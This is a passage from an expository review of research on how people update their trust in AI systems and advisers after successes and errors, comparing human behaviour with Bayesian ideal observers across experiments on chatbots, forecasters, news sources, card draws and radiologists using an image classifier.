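The results for the reversed AI show more clearly that some people failed to learn from the evidence. With this AI, 44% of participants were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% for each of the other AIs. Most people reasonably begin by assuming that higher confidence means higher accuracy. Suppose an observer is 99% sure that the stated confidence can be taken at face value and gives a 1% chance that it is reversed, so that 70% really means 30%. Each answer from the reversed AI multiplies the odds in favour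 of a reversal by a geometric mean of about 2.7, so after five typical answers the observer would think a reversal more likely than not.

Participants who did not learn started with a positive sensitivity and ended, on average, with a sensitivity of almost exactly zero. They apparently stopped believing that confidence signaled a correct answer but did not learn that it signaled a wrong one. A wrong starting assumption can excuse the participants who saw ChatGPT solve or fail one problem, but it is a weaker excuse after 50 answers that contradict it.

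### Obvious errors

Some errors are also more noticeable than others. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, March 2026) examined how well people estimate the reliability of an automated decision aid when their experience with it and the salience of its errors vary. It assessed whether the estimates were sensitive to differences in reliability and whether they were calibrated, meaning close to the true values, but neither standard is an ideal-observer benchmark.

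How obvious an error is can matter to an ideal observer, but only indirectly. Errors are often obvious when the task is easy for people, and easy tasks may reveal more about ability. A user who notices only the obvious errors also has to allow for the ones they missed, unless they find out after every trial whether the aid was right.

Salience might help explain why people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, a common finding reported in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. The paper suggests that people may expect automation to be perfect, which would give its errors disproportionate weight. High expectations alone cannot make a counting observer underestimate an aid's record, because the observer's estimate always lies between its starting estimate and the success rate it has observed. If the observer expects perfection from an aid that is right 90%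 of the time, its estimate may drop sharply after the first error but will not fall below the success rate it has seen. Lasting underestimation would require another factor, such as the extra weight on errors in Guo and Yang's model.

Researchers could test whether obvious errors have such an effect by making some errors more conspicuous than others while keeping the difficulty of the task and the AI's stated confidence the same. If people learned the outcome of every trial and still lowered their estimates more after the conspicuous errors, neither difficulty nor unnoticed errors could justify the difference.

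## Learning when feedback is clear, noisy or absent

In most of the experiments so far, participants found out after every trial whether the AI had been right. Outside the laboratory, people often ask an AI because they don't know the answer, so they miss many of its errors. An ideal observer can use only the errors it can detect. Researchers therefore have to work out what a person could have known before they call that person's steady trust in a faulty system an underreaction.

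### What a disagreement is worth

A user who never sees the right answer may still have an opinion. Suppose the user answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time alone, while the AI is right 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that the user is no more likely to be wrong on the questions that the AI gets wrong. The two can disagree in two ways:

user right, AI wrong: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

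user wrong, AI right: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

The user and the AI disagree on 34% of questions, and the AI is wrong in 0.07/0.34 = 21% of those cases. A disagreement doubles the chance that the AI is wrong, but the user is still almost four times as likely as the AI to be wrong.

The 21% figure depends on how often the user and the AI miss the same questions. If the user misses every question the AI gets wrong, the AI is right in every disagreement. If the user gets all of those questions right, the AI is wrong in 25% of disagreements.

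A disagreement is even weaker evidence of which version of the two-version assistant the user has. The better version, which is right 95% of the time, would disagree with this user on 32% of questions. The worse version, which is right 45% of the time, would disagree on 52%. The likelihood ratio is 32/52, so one disagreement lowers the expected reliability from 90% to 87.4%, while a confirmed error lowers it to 67.5%. It takes about five disagreements in a row to match one confirmed error.

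How much users can learn from disagreeing with the AI depends on their own accuracy. Someone who does no better than a coin toss will disagree with both versions half the time, so they learn nothing from disagreements. Someone who is justifiably 99% sure of an answer should lower their estimate of the AI from 90% to about 70% when it contradicts them. A user whose estimate drops this much may therefore have updated correctly without ever seeing the right answer.

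If the user who is right 70% of the time treated their own answers as correct, they would count the AI as correct whenever it agreed with them, and would eventually estimate its reliability at 66% instead of 90%. More experience would not correct this mistake.

### Opinions that outlast the outcome

Once users know the right answer, their earlier opinion should give them no further evidence about an AI of fixed reliability. *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise* (Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2013) found that people seem to use it anyway. In a brain scanner, 25 participants bet for or against forecasters who predicted whether the price of an imaginary asset would rise or fall. Participants won a dollar for each correct bet and lost a dollar for each wrong one. After each bet, they saw the forecast and then whether the price had risen or fallen.

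The researchers presented four of the forecasters as people and four as algorithms, but the two kinds differed only in their pictures and descriptions. The researchers had fixed each forecaster's accuracy at between 30% and 70%, whatever the asset did.

Boorman and colleagues compared four Bayesian models of the bets. All had one adjustable parameter per participant, and a lower BIC means a better fit:

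| Model | What changes the estimate of a forecaster | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Agreement with the participant's view, then the outcome | 6,253 |
| Evidence | The outcome only | 6,531 |
| Simulation | Agreement with the participant's view only | 6,789 |
| Full | Joint learning about the asset and the forecaster | 7,044 |

The evidence model is the counting observer, with every accuracy equally likely at the start, and it is the ideal learner for this task. In the simulation model, participants use their own view as a shortcut for the truth. The sequential model, which fitted best, counts every forecast twice, once for whether the participant agreed with it and once for whether it was correct. If a new forecaster's first prediction is wrong, the counting observer's estimate of the forecaster's accuracy falls from 50% to 33%. In the sequential model, the estimate ends at 50% if the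 participant had agreed with the prediction, because the agreement counts as a success and the outcome as a failure. If the participant had disagreed, both count as failures and the estimate falls to 25%.

Participants therefore underreacted to errors they had shared and overreacted to errors they had foreseen, compared with the counting observer. But participants did not know that accuracy was fixed. The researchers had told them that the algorithms were programmed to track the asset and that the people differed in their ability to do so. If an asset has a 75% chance of rising, a skilled forecaster predicts a rise and is wrong 25% of the time. An unskilled forecaster who guesses predicts a rise half the time, and so wrongly predicts one only 12.5% of the time. A failed prediction of a rise is then evidence of skill, and an observer who knew the odds should judge the forecaster by the prediction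 and ignore the outcome.

Boorman and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the forecasters tracked the asset much as they did themselves. That belief could justify some use of agreement, but participants probably weren't ideal learners even on that assumption, because the full model, which would be optimal if the asset's predictability and the forecaster's ability together determined performance, fitted worst of the four.

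Across all trials, participants' bets responded about equally to the records of people and algorithms. A difference appeared only when the researchers took agreement into account. Participants penalised algorithms more than people for errors they had agreed with, and gave people more credit for correct predictions they had agreed with. (Two sentences in the paper's results say that the harsher penalty followed errors participants had *disagreed* with, but the abstract and the fitted learning rates both say "agreed".)

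Participants saw the outcomes in both cases, so the difference lies in how they treated the same evidence. It does not establish which treatment was closer to ideal. Participants may have been too lenient towards people, too harsh towards algorithms, or both. They may also have expected a competent algorithm to avoid mistakes that a human would make, in which case the same error would be stronger evidence against the algorithm.

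### When the feedback is itself unreliable

Between seeing the right answer and seeing nothing lies the common case of a second source that is usually right. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, studied this with news sources instead of AI. Participants imagined living on a planet where either a blue or a green policy was better on each trial. A news station showed the votes of its five experts, and participants stated how confident they were in each policy. They met four stations for 28 trials each:

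| Station | Chance that an expert votes blue when blue is better | Chance that an expert votes green when green is better |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 75% |
| Random | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite | 25% | 25% |
| Biased towards blue | 90% | 50% |

In one experiment, 123 participants learned after each trial which policy had been better. The ideal calculation is then simple, with one counting observer tracking the experts' votes when blue is better and another when green is better. In a second experiment, 111 participants instead saw the votes of an independent council of five, and knew that each member was right 75% of the time.

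This noise should have impaired learning only slightly. By Bayes' rule, a unanimous council is right 99.6% of the time and a four-to-one majority 96%, and about two-thirds of votes are this clear. Only a three-to-two majority, which is right 75% of the time, leaves much doubt. An ideal observer can weight each council vote by how likely it is to be right, and the one that Schulz and colleagues simulated did almost as well with noisy feedback as with the truth.

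People did worse than this observer in both experiments, and noisy feedback hurt them more. With full feedback, they learned on average to believe the reverse of what the opposite station reported. With noisy feedback, they were wrong more often than right about that station's reports in the first half of its trials, and by the end they mostly ignored it. In later test trials, though, they leaned slightly against its reports.

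The biased station was the hardest. With full feedback, people on average made some allowance for its bias, although many individuals did not. With noisy feedback, their answers showed no significant allowance for it. Even without feedback, anyone who knew that the two policies were equally likely to be better could have suspected a bias, because 70% of this station's votes were for blue.

These participants learned too little from the evidence they had, partly because of their starting beliefs. Schulz and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model with nine adjustable parameters to each person and found that people initially expected an expert to vote for the better policy 60% of the time with full feedback and 68% with noisy feedback. The ideal observer started at 50%. A favourable prior is sensible outside the experiment, where most sources try to be right, but it makes people slower to recognise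 an opposite source.

With full feedback, the fitted model also had separate learning rates for evidence that a station was helpful and evidence that it was unhelpful. The ratio of the two rates averaged 1.09, which was not significantly different from 1. In the models of trust ratings, failures often weighed more than successes, but this model, which used stated probabilities and estimated each person's prior, showed no special sensitivity to failure.

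Unreliable feedback can also lead people to learn too much. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, participants chose between two slot machines but heard about the results only from computer agents that sometimes gave false reports. They learned more from agents whose reports were more often true, as an ideal observer would. But in one experiment they also learned from agents whose reports they should have ignored.

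### Assistants that were always wrong

The most direct evidence about AI comes from four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those five again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI language model that the researchers told to argue for a particular answer.

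The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. A "helpful" assistant argued for the right answer every time, a "mixed" one half the time and an "unhelpful" one never. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's answer, and the main measure was how often the participant gave in.

- **Experiment 1** (123 students) revealed the right answer after every conversation. The fifth question was one on which the participant had little confidence, and the assistant was right about half the time.
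- **Experiment 2** (128 students) was the same without the right answers.
- **Experiment 3** (420 students) assigned people at random to receive the right answers or not. It also compared conversations with bare hints that stated an answer and gave no reason. The fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong.
- **Experiment 4** (263 decision-makers recruited online) revealed the right answers and compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers. The fifth question was one the participant felt confident about, and the adviser was right about half the time.

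The table shows the percentage of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Experiment | Right answers shown | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
| 3, conversation | No | 38 | – | 48 |
| 3, hint | Yes | 25 | – | 6 |
| 3, hint | No | 19 | – | 16 |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90 | 55 | – |
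| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51 | 45 | – |

When people received feedback, they relied much more on an AI that had been right, but without feedback the AI's track record made no significant difference in any comparison. Reliance also started high. In Experiment 4, participants gave in to the AI in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any track record.

The design gave participants who received no feedback little evidence of the errors they appeared to miss. Each person had been right on two of the first four questions and wrong on the other two. The helpful assistant disagreed with the two wrong answers and the unhelpful one with the two right answers, so each assistant agreed twice and disagreed twice. Participants were also highly confident in all four answers, averaging 93 out of 100 in Experiment 2, so their confidence did little to help them tell the assistants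 apart. An ideal observer who saw only bare hints would have had almost no basis for trusting one assistant more than the other.

Participants could also judge the assistant by the quality of its arguments. In the first conversations of Experiments 1 and 2, when the assistant disagreed with participants, it persuaded 84% of them if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. Participants were thus 2.7 times as likely to remain unconvinced when it was wrong (43% against 16%). If these rates held for both disagreements, about 18% of people with the unhelpful assistant would remain unconvinced twice, which would favour "always wrong" over "always right" by about 7 to 1. But about 32% would be convinced twice, which would favour "always right" by about 2 to 1.

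Even evidence of 7 to 1 would not persuade an observer who initially thought an always-wrong assistant was 50 times less likely than an always-right one. The arguments may also have been weaker evidence than this calculation assumes, because the corresponding gap in the first conversations of Experiment 3 was only 6 percentage points (65% against 59%). Most people without feedback therefore never had strong evidence that the assistant was unreliable.

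Even without feedback, participants in Experiment 2 were more suspicious of the other two assistants than of the helpful one. At the end, they rated how often the adviser had said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.0 for the helpful assistant and 4.0 for each of the others. With feedback, the averages were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6. This suspicion need not have changed their behaviour, because they were unsure about the fifth question, and an adviser they doubted can still be better than a guess.

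Jones and colleagues contrast their findings with two earlier studies in which people did learn an adviser's quality without feedback. In Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), people estimated the years of historical events. An adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450 is obviously wrong, whereas a wrong answer to a two-option question may look plausible. In Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Agreement helps people judge an adviser when they are usually right themselves, but Jones and colleagues designed their task so that participants were wrong half the time.

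### Four confirmed errors

With feedback, people had clear evidence but may not have used enough of it. In Experiment 1, 61% still gave in to an assistant that had just been wrong four times out of four. Participants' average confidence in their own answer was 21 on a scale from 0 (a guess) to 100 (certainty), or about a 60% chance of being right. A counting observer that started with a reliability estimate of 90% and a prior strength of 10 would still put the assistant's reliability at 9/14, or 64%, after the four errors, and should follow it. With a prior strength of 5, the estimate would fall to 50%, and the observer should keep its own answer. Jones and colleagues did not measure these priors, so the 61% could reflect underreaction or a firm prior.

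Experiment 3 is a stricter test because people were almost certain of their answer to the fifth question. After four errors, no counting observer that started at 90% could still trust the assistant over such an answer. With feedback, 21% of participants gave in to the unhelpful assistant in conversation, but this was not significantly more than the researchers would expect from chance switching (p = 0.067). Most people had taken the errors seriously. Those who gave in may have underreacted to the errors or found the assistant's last argument convincing on its merits.

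Feedback had also just shown participants that two of their four confident answers were wrong. This could justify the choice of the 67% who gave up a correct answer after the helpful assistant disagreed, even though they relied on it too much when judged by the outcome. Suppose they now expected their own confident answers to be right 75% of the time and the assistant's to be right 93% of the time. If the errors were independent, the assistant would be wrong in only 18% of their disagreements, so an ideal observer would also have switched.

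In Experiment 4, people relied on the AI 35 percentage points more when its record was perfect than when it was mixed. For human advisers, the difference was only 6 points and was not statistically significant. The AI and the human advisers had the same outcomes, so a counting observer with equal priors for both would have responded equally to each. People may have underreacted to the human advisers' records or overreacted to the AI's.

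The label "AI" probably does not explain the gap, because the researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor". Of the participants with a human adviser, 53% thought it was an AI, and they gave in about as often as the rest. But the AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and its success depended less clearly on whether it was right. Humans persuaded 65% of participants when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one, while the AI persuaded 78% and 63%. The AI's success fell less when it was wrong, but the difference from humans was not significant. If an AI can defend a wrong answer nearly as well as a right one, its arguments give a user without feedback little evidence about its reliability.

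### When advice quietly gets worse

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a gradual decline in accuracy, a less extreme case than an assistant that is always wrong. Their 131 participants classified 216 images without help, either sorting geometric shapes into two types or telling photographs from AI-generated pictures. On another day, they classified images again with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first three blocks of 24 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and 90% again in the last three. Peters and Scharlau mention feedback only for practice trials, so participants apparently had to judge the advice by their own view of each image.

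Their reported trust changed during the decline, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. The abstract reports that trust rose and distrust fell, while the results and discussion report the opposite, as does Peters in a quote in Paderborn University's press release, *AI study shows*. The printed regression coefficients, read together with the weights for comparing time points, indicate that trust rose. The data are online, so plotting the raw ratings could settle the question.

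An ideal observer who didn't see the right answers would have had trouble noticing this decline. The published counts imply that participants alone were right on about two-thirds of the images, whether or not the AI's advice was correct. During the three bad blocks, the AI made about 29 errors, rather than the 7 expected at its usual accuracy. An observer who saw the right answers would almost certainly have noticed, because the evidence would typically favour the actual decline over steady 90% accuracy by tens of billions to one.

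But someone who could only compare the advice with their own judgment would have seen about 34 disagreements instead of 27, and that number often varies by four or more by chance. This evidence would typically favour the decline by only about 6 to 1. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because people were surer of some images than of others, and a confident disagreement is more informative.

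If trust fell, participants therefore noticed a weak signal, though ratings on a seven-point scale cannot show whether they overreacted. If trust rose, it moved in the wrong direction, but most participants had only weak evidence against the AI. All participants had also heard that the AI had done very well in a validation test, which was a reason to give a few extra disagreements little weight.

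Peters and Scharlau also told about half of the participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The instruction barely changed how they used the advice. They followed 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the right advice, compared with 46% and 86% among the others. A warning can make people look harder for errors without giving them the right answers that would reveal those errors.

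## Why people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence

Even when people see every right answer, the size of a belief change does not show how they used the evidence. A belief can fall too far after an error because the person gave the error too much weight, or because they gave too little weight to what they believed before. Economists separate these mistakes with a regression that David Grether introduced in 1980:

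log posterior odds = weight on prior × log prior odds + weight on evidence × log likelihood ratio

If both weights are 1, this is the odds form of Bayes' rule, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds. An evidence weight below 1 is underinference, and one above 1 is overinference. A prior weight below 1 is base-rate neglect.

### How underweighted evidence can look like overreaction

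Suppose a system is right either 95% or 70% of the time, and a user starts with odds of 9 to 1 that it is the 95% system. The 95% system errs 5% of the time and the 70% system errs 30% of the time, so an error has a likelihood ratio of 5/30, or 1/6. By Bayes' rule, the odds after one error are 9 × 1/6 = 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance that it is the 95% system.

Now suppose the user gives both terms a weight of 0.6. In odds form, this means raising both numbers to the power of 0.6:

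9^0.6 × (1/6)^0.6 = 3.74 × 0.34 = 1.28

The user ends at 56%. Their belief fell by 34 points instead of 30, so they overreacted even though they gave the error only 60% of its proper weight. Base-rate neglect explains the overreaction, because it would have lowered their belief from 90% to 79% without any evidence.

The same user responds even more strangely to a success, which has a likelihood ratio of 95/70, or 1.36. Under Bayes' rule, the belief should rise from 90% to 92.4%, but this user lowers it to 82%.

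The two mistakes can also cancel out. Someone who gives the prior a weight of 0.8 and the error a weight of 0.75 ends at 60%, as an ideal observer would. A study that recorded only the response to one error could not detect either mistake.

Measuring a person's trust after both a success and an error is more informative than measuring it after only one of them. If the person gives successes and errors the same weight, the difference between their log odds after a success and after an error depends only on that weight. But people probably don't weight the two equally when one is much stronger evidence than the other.

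### Where overreaction turns into underreaction

Laboratory experiments have mostly found that people underreact to evidence, but the evidence they used was mostly fairly strong. In the standard experiments where people saw a single piece of evidence, its likelihood ratio was never below 1.5. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) tested much weaker evidence.

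Researchers told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards, each with equal probability. In the main version, the decks mirrored each other, so if 60% of the green deck was spades, 60% of the purple deck was diamonds. Participants saw one card from the chosen deck and stated how likely each deck was. In the 60% example, seeing a spade should raise the probability of the green deck from 50% to 60%. The researchers varied the share of the majority suit from 50.5% to 95.3%.

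On average, participants overreacted when this share was below about 64% and underreacted when it was above. A share of 64% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Measuring strength as the size of the log likelihood ratio, Augenblick and colleagues found that people treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. A simple curve fitted these responses well:

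perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

When the two decks were identical, so that a card revealed nothing, 96% of answers were exactly 50%. Participants therefore did not change their answers simply because they felt obliged to.

In a second experiment, another 500 people started from probabilities of one in two, one in three or one in four. The turning point between overreaction and underreaction was now 68%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. People neglected base rates slightly, giving the prior an estimated weight of 0.94 to 0.98.

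The third experiment replaced the cards with basketball. Five hundred fans estimated a team's chance of winning after it made or missed a shot, and the researchers took the correct answers from a calculator based on past games. A basket is weak evidence of who will win when it comes early in a game, and much stronger evidence near the end. Fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times their proper weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of their proper weight.

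### Evidence from betting and share prices

Augenblick and colleagues also looked for the pattern in bets on about 260,000 sporting events and in roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500, an index of American share prices. These prices imply probabilities, but nobody knows the correct probability at each moment, so the researchers used a property that all Bayesian beliefs share. On average, the sum of squared belief changes must equal the fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a belief p is p(1 − p).

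If a price implies a 50% chance of winning, then 60%, then 50% again, the squared changes add up to 0.02 but uncertainty has not fallen. This can happen to a Bayesian in one game, but if it happens too often across thousands of games, the market is overreacting.

Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each piece of news revealed little about it, but they generally moved too little when the outcome was near. In the options market, the shift from overreaction to underreaction came about two weeks before the contracts expired. This evidence is less direct than the experimental evidence because time to the outcome is only a stand-in for the strength of the news, and prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk.

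### Imprecise perception of strength

Augenblick and colleagues propose that people usually know which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Because people are partly aware of this, they adjust their estimate towards the strength they would normally expect, which makes weak evidence seem stronger than it is and strong evidence seem weaker. They adjust more when their estimate is less precise. Aina and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake when they treated two colours of ball as about equally informative.

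Differences between people and between rounds fit this account. The pattern was stronger in the early rounds, among people whose weights varied more from question to question, and among people with lower scores on a short reasoning test. It also seemed stronger among people who were less certain of their answers, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. People would perceive strength imprecisely if they had difficulty with the arithmetic or attended to only part of the evidence, but these findings do not identify the cause.

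### What the pattern predicts for an AI's successes and errors

These experiments did not involve AI, so applying them to trust in AI is an inference. For the system that is right either 95% or 70% of the time, a success is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.36, and an error is strong evidence, with a ratio of 1/6. If people treat these outcomes as participants treated the cards, they will probably overreact to successes and underreact to errors. The usual account is the opposite, that people are too harsh on an AI that makes a mistake.

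The table applies the fitted curves to a user who starts 90% sure they have the better kind of system. The unmirrored decks come from a version of the first experiment in which one suit was stronger evidence than the other, just as an AI's errors are stronger evidence than its successes.

| Curve | Belief after a success | Belief after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 92.4% | 60% |
| Cards, mirrored decks | 92.8% | 70% |
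| Cards, unmirrored decks | 93.3% | 74% |
| Basketball | 92.0% | 84% |

The predicted overreaction to one success is less than one percentage point, but it can build up over several. Suppose a user thinks both kinds of system are equally likely, then sees five successes followed by an error. An ideal observer would put the chance of the better kind at 82% after the successes and 43% after the error. A user following the curve for mirrored decks would put it at 86% and then 60%, and would still favour the better kind when the evidence favours the worse one.

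Trust ratings in Yang and colleagues' picture experiment moved about equally far whatever the aid's reliability, which offers some indirect support for the idea that people are insensitive to the strength of evidence.

### What could defeat the prediction

The prediction about successes depends on where the turning point is. The curve for the basketball fans implies a turning point at a likelihood ratio of about 1.24, so people who followed it would slightly underreact to a success with a ratio of 1.36. In a 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues report that the turning point also varied with the size of the deck, from 61% with 337 cards to 68% with 1,665. The prediction about errors is more robust, because a ratio of 1/6 is well past the turning point in every experiment.

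A larger problem is that participants in the card experiments knew what was in each deck, whereas users of an AI have to guess how often good and bad systems fail. Suppose a user believes that a good system errs 1% of the time and a bad one 30%, so that an error has a ratio of 1/30. Even if the user underweighted the error according to the curve for mirrored decks, their confidence that the system is good would drop from 90% to 49%. A researcher who assumed a ratio of 1/6 would expect 60% and record an overreaction.

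People may also ignore very weak evidence, an exception that Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge. A user who expects correct answers may barely notice another one. But an error after a long run of successes contradicts what the user has come to believe, and Augenblick and colleagues cite an experiment by Kieren, Müller-Dethard and Weber in which people overreacted to such evidence.

The wording of the question could matter too. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found that people underreacted to evidence when they inferred which hidden state they were in, but overreacted to the same evidence when they revised forecasts of future outcomes. Users make an inference when asked which kind of system they have, and a forecast when asked whether its next answer will be correct. Experiments on AI usually ask for the forecast. People don't always overreact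 when forecasting, though, since the slope of 0.52 in Biswas and colleagues' experiment came from forecasts.

Real AI systems also differ in more ways than two decks of cards do. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) proposes a model in which people simplify a problem and then process it imprecisely. The model predicts that people overreact in complex environments, and a user who has to consider many possible levels of reliability may be in such an environment.

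Base-rate neglect could also make people appear to overreact to errors, but only if it were stronger than in these experiments. With the curve for mirrored decks, the weight on the prior would have to be less than about 0.8 for the belief to fall below 60% after an error.

Researchers could test the prediction by reversing which outcome is the stronger evidence. Suppose a system is right either 30% or 5% of the time. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 6, and an error has a ratio of 1/1.36. If the strength of the evidence determines how people react, they should underreact to this system's successes and perhaps overreact slightly to its errors. If people are instead especially sensitive to errors, they should overreact to the errors of both systems.

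### How much weight radiologists give an AI's predictions

Grether's regression can also measure how much people use an AI's answer when they have their own information. The evidence is then the AI's prediction about a case rather than its record of successes and errors. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this with 227 radiologists, who estimated the probability that patients had various conditions visible on chest X-rays. In some cases, they also saw the probabilities from an image classifier developed in 2019. The classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average.

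The researchers estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases both with and without the AI. In the best-fitting model, the weight was 0.26 on the AI's prediction and 0.88 on the radiologist's own information. Suppose a radiologist would put the probability of a condition at 20% without the AI, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of the condition. If the two sources were independent, Bayes' rule would give 60%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would say 32%.

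But the radiologist and the AI have looked at the same X-ray, so the radiologist's 20% already reflects part of what the AI detects. Suppose the rest has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The correct answer is then 27%, and the radiologist who says 32% has overreacted. The weight of 0.26 alone therefore does not show that radiologists moved too little.

Agarwal and colleagues compared three ways in which radiologists might treat this overlap:

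| How radiologists treat the overlap | Weight on the AI | Weight on own information |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Allow for it within the condition they are judging | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Allow for it across all the patient's conditions | 0.53 | 1.02 |

The AI's weight is well below 1 in every row, but it doubles when the calculation accounts for all the overlap. The first model fitted clearly better than the others, so radiologists seem to give the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own information and wrongly treat it as independent of what they have already seen.

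Together, these mistakes can move a belief in the wrong direction. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although by the Bayesian benchmark they should have lowered them. If 10% of patients have a condition, for example, a prediction of 30% looks like evidence for it, even if the radiologist's own estimate from the X-ray was higher.

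All of this depends on an assumption about what the radiologists saw. The researchers could not observe it, so they used the probabilities each radiologist had given without the AI. They had to assume that these probabilities captured everything the radiologist's information had in common with the AI's, apart from the true diagnosis. If both had detected a shadow that the radiologist's probabilities did not fully reflect, the calculation would probably overstate how much the AI added and make the radiologist seem to underweight it more than they did. The true diagnosis was itself an estimate, based on the average judgment of five specialists.

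A low weight could also reflect a belief that the AI is unreliable. In a survey after the experiment, only 16% of participants called the AI inaccurate. But Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists broke Bayes' rule or applied it to a mistaken idea of how the AI works. Either way, people can give an AI too little weight for reasons unrelated to any particular error. Researchers who find low reliance after an error therefore need to know how much weight people gave the AI beforehand.

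## When a lower estimate of reliability should change reliance

A user's beliefs about an AI can shift by degrees, but the user often has to either accept its answer or use their own. If all errors are equally bad and the user can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, an ideal user relies on the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than they are, so the threshold for relying on it is the user's own accuracy.

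A counting observer with a prior strength of 10 lowers its estimate of the AI's reliability from 90% to 82% after one error. Someone who is right 75% of the time without the AI should then keep accepting every answer, while someone who is right 85% of the time should stop accepting any. A researcher who looked only at behaviour might call the first person complacent and the second harsh, even though both responded correctly to the same estimate.

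Users can also make the right choice with a mistaken estimate of the AI's reliability. If the 75% user overreacts and lowers their estimate to 76%, they still choose correctly. When an error near the threshold does lead to the wrong choice, the user loses few correct answers. If the 85% user underreacts and lowers their estimate only to 86%, they wrongly keep relying on the AI, but they get only about three fewer answers right in every hundred.

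*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that access to an AI can't make people worse off if they combine its judgment with their own optimally, and that it helps them less the more expert they are. An expert who gives up an AI after one error therefore loses less than a novice who does the same.

Researchers can avoid the all-or-nothing problem by asking people how much they would pay to use an AI. Anthis and colleagues did this with their diagram tool. A computer drew a random price, and participants bought one use of the tool if their bid was at least that high. For someone who cares only about average earnings, the best bid is the 50-cent reward multiplied by the chance of success. Participants who had watched the tool succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time bid an average of 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively, which by this rule implies chances of 54%,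 48% and 42%.

A counting observer that started at 39% with a prior strength of about 23 would make the same bids. Anthis and colleagues did not measure priors, so nobody knows whether participants' beliefs were that firm. Participants wrote the prompts and may have doubted their own skill, but this would probably have lowered all bids by the same proportion. Participants who bid 27 cents after one error would then have bid 15 cents after five, rather than 21.

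### What an error costs

When errors differ in cost, the ideal user compares expected losses and relies on the AI if

(1 − AI's reliability) × average cost of its errors < (1 − own accuracy) × average cost of own errors

If the AI's errors do three times as much harm as the user's, perhaps because the user notices their own mistakes sooner, a user who is right 75% of the time should rely on the AI only if it is right more than 91.7% of the time. If the AI's accuracy fell from 93% to 91%, the user should stop relying on it, even though it would still be right far more often than the user.

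A severe error can change the best choice even when the estimate of reliability barely changes. Suppose an assistant has answered 9,000 of 10,000 questions correctly, but the record doesn't show how serious its errors were. A minor error costs $1 and a severe one $50. Working alone, the user is right 80% of the time and makes only minor errors, at an average cost of 20 cents per task. The user believes that 1% of the assistant's errors are severe and gives this belief the weight of 50 observed errors. The assistant's average error then costs $1.49, or about 15 cents per task, so the user should rely on it. If the assistant then makes a severe error, the user's estimate of the severe share rises to about 2.9% and the assistant's expected cost to about 24 cents per task, so the user should work alone, although the assistant's estimated reliability is still about 90%.

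Now the assistant makes a severe error. Its estimated reliability falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but the estimated share of errors that are severe rises from 1% to 2.9%. This raises the expected cost per task to about 24 cents, so the user should stop using the assistant. A study that measured only reliability would record that decision as a drastic overreaction.

When the benefits of using an AI are large enough, a lower estimate of its reliability need not change how much someone relies on it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that errors, even consequential ones, did not significantly change how people used AI if they felt that it let them do more. One participant explained, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." People who already expect errors, and gain far more from the AI than they lose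 from its errors, have no reason to change how they use it after another one. But these gains and losses are self-reported, and someone who overestimated the gains would give the same account.

### The right amount of reliance on the wrong cases

The threshold becomes less useful when people can tell some of the AI's good answers from its bad ones. The best policy is then to accept some answers and reject others. Guo and colleagues' framework measures how well people do this. It requires people to answer every question themselves before they see the AI's answer, and it treats the final decision as a choice between the two.

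In an invented example, a person and an AI answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 700 right. They agree on 600 questions, and both are right on 500 of those. They disagree on the other 400, of which 200 are long and 200 are short. The AI is right on 80% of these long questions, and the person is right on 80% of these short ones.

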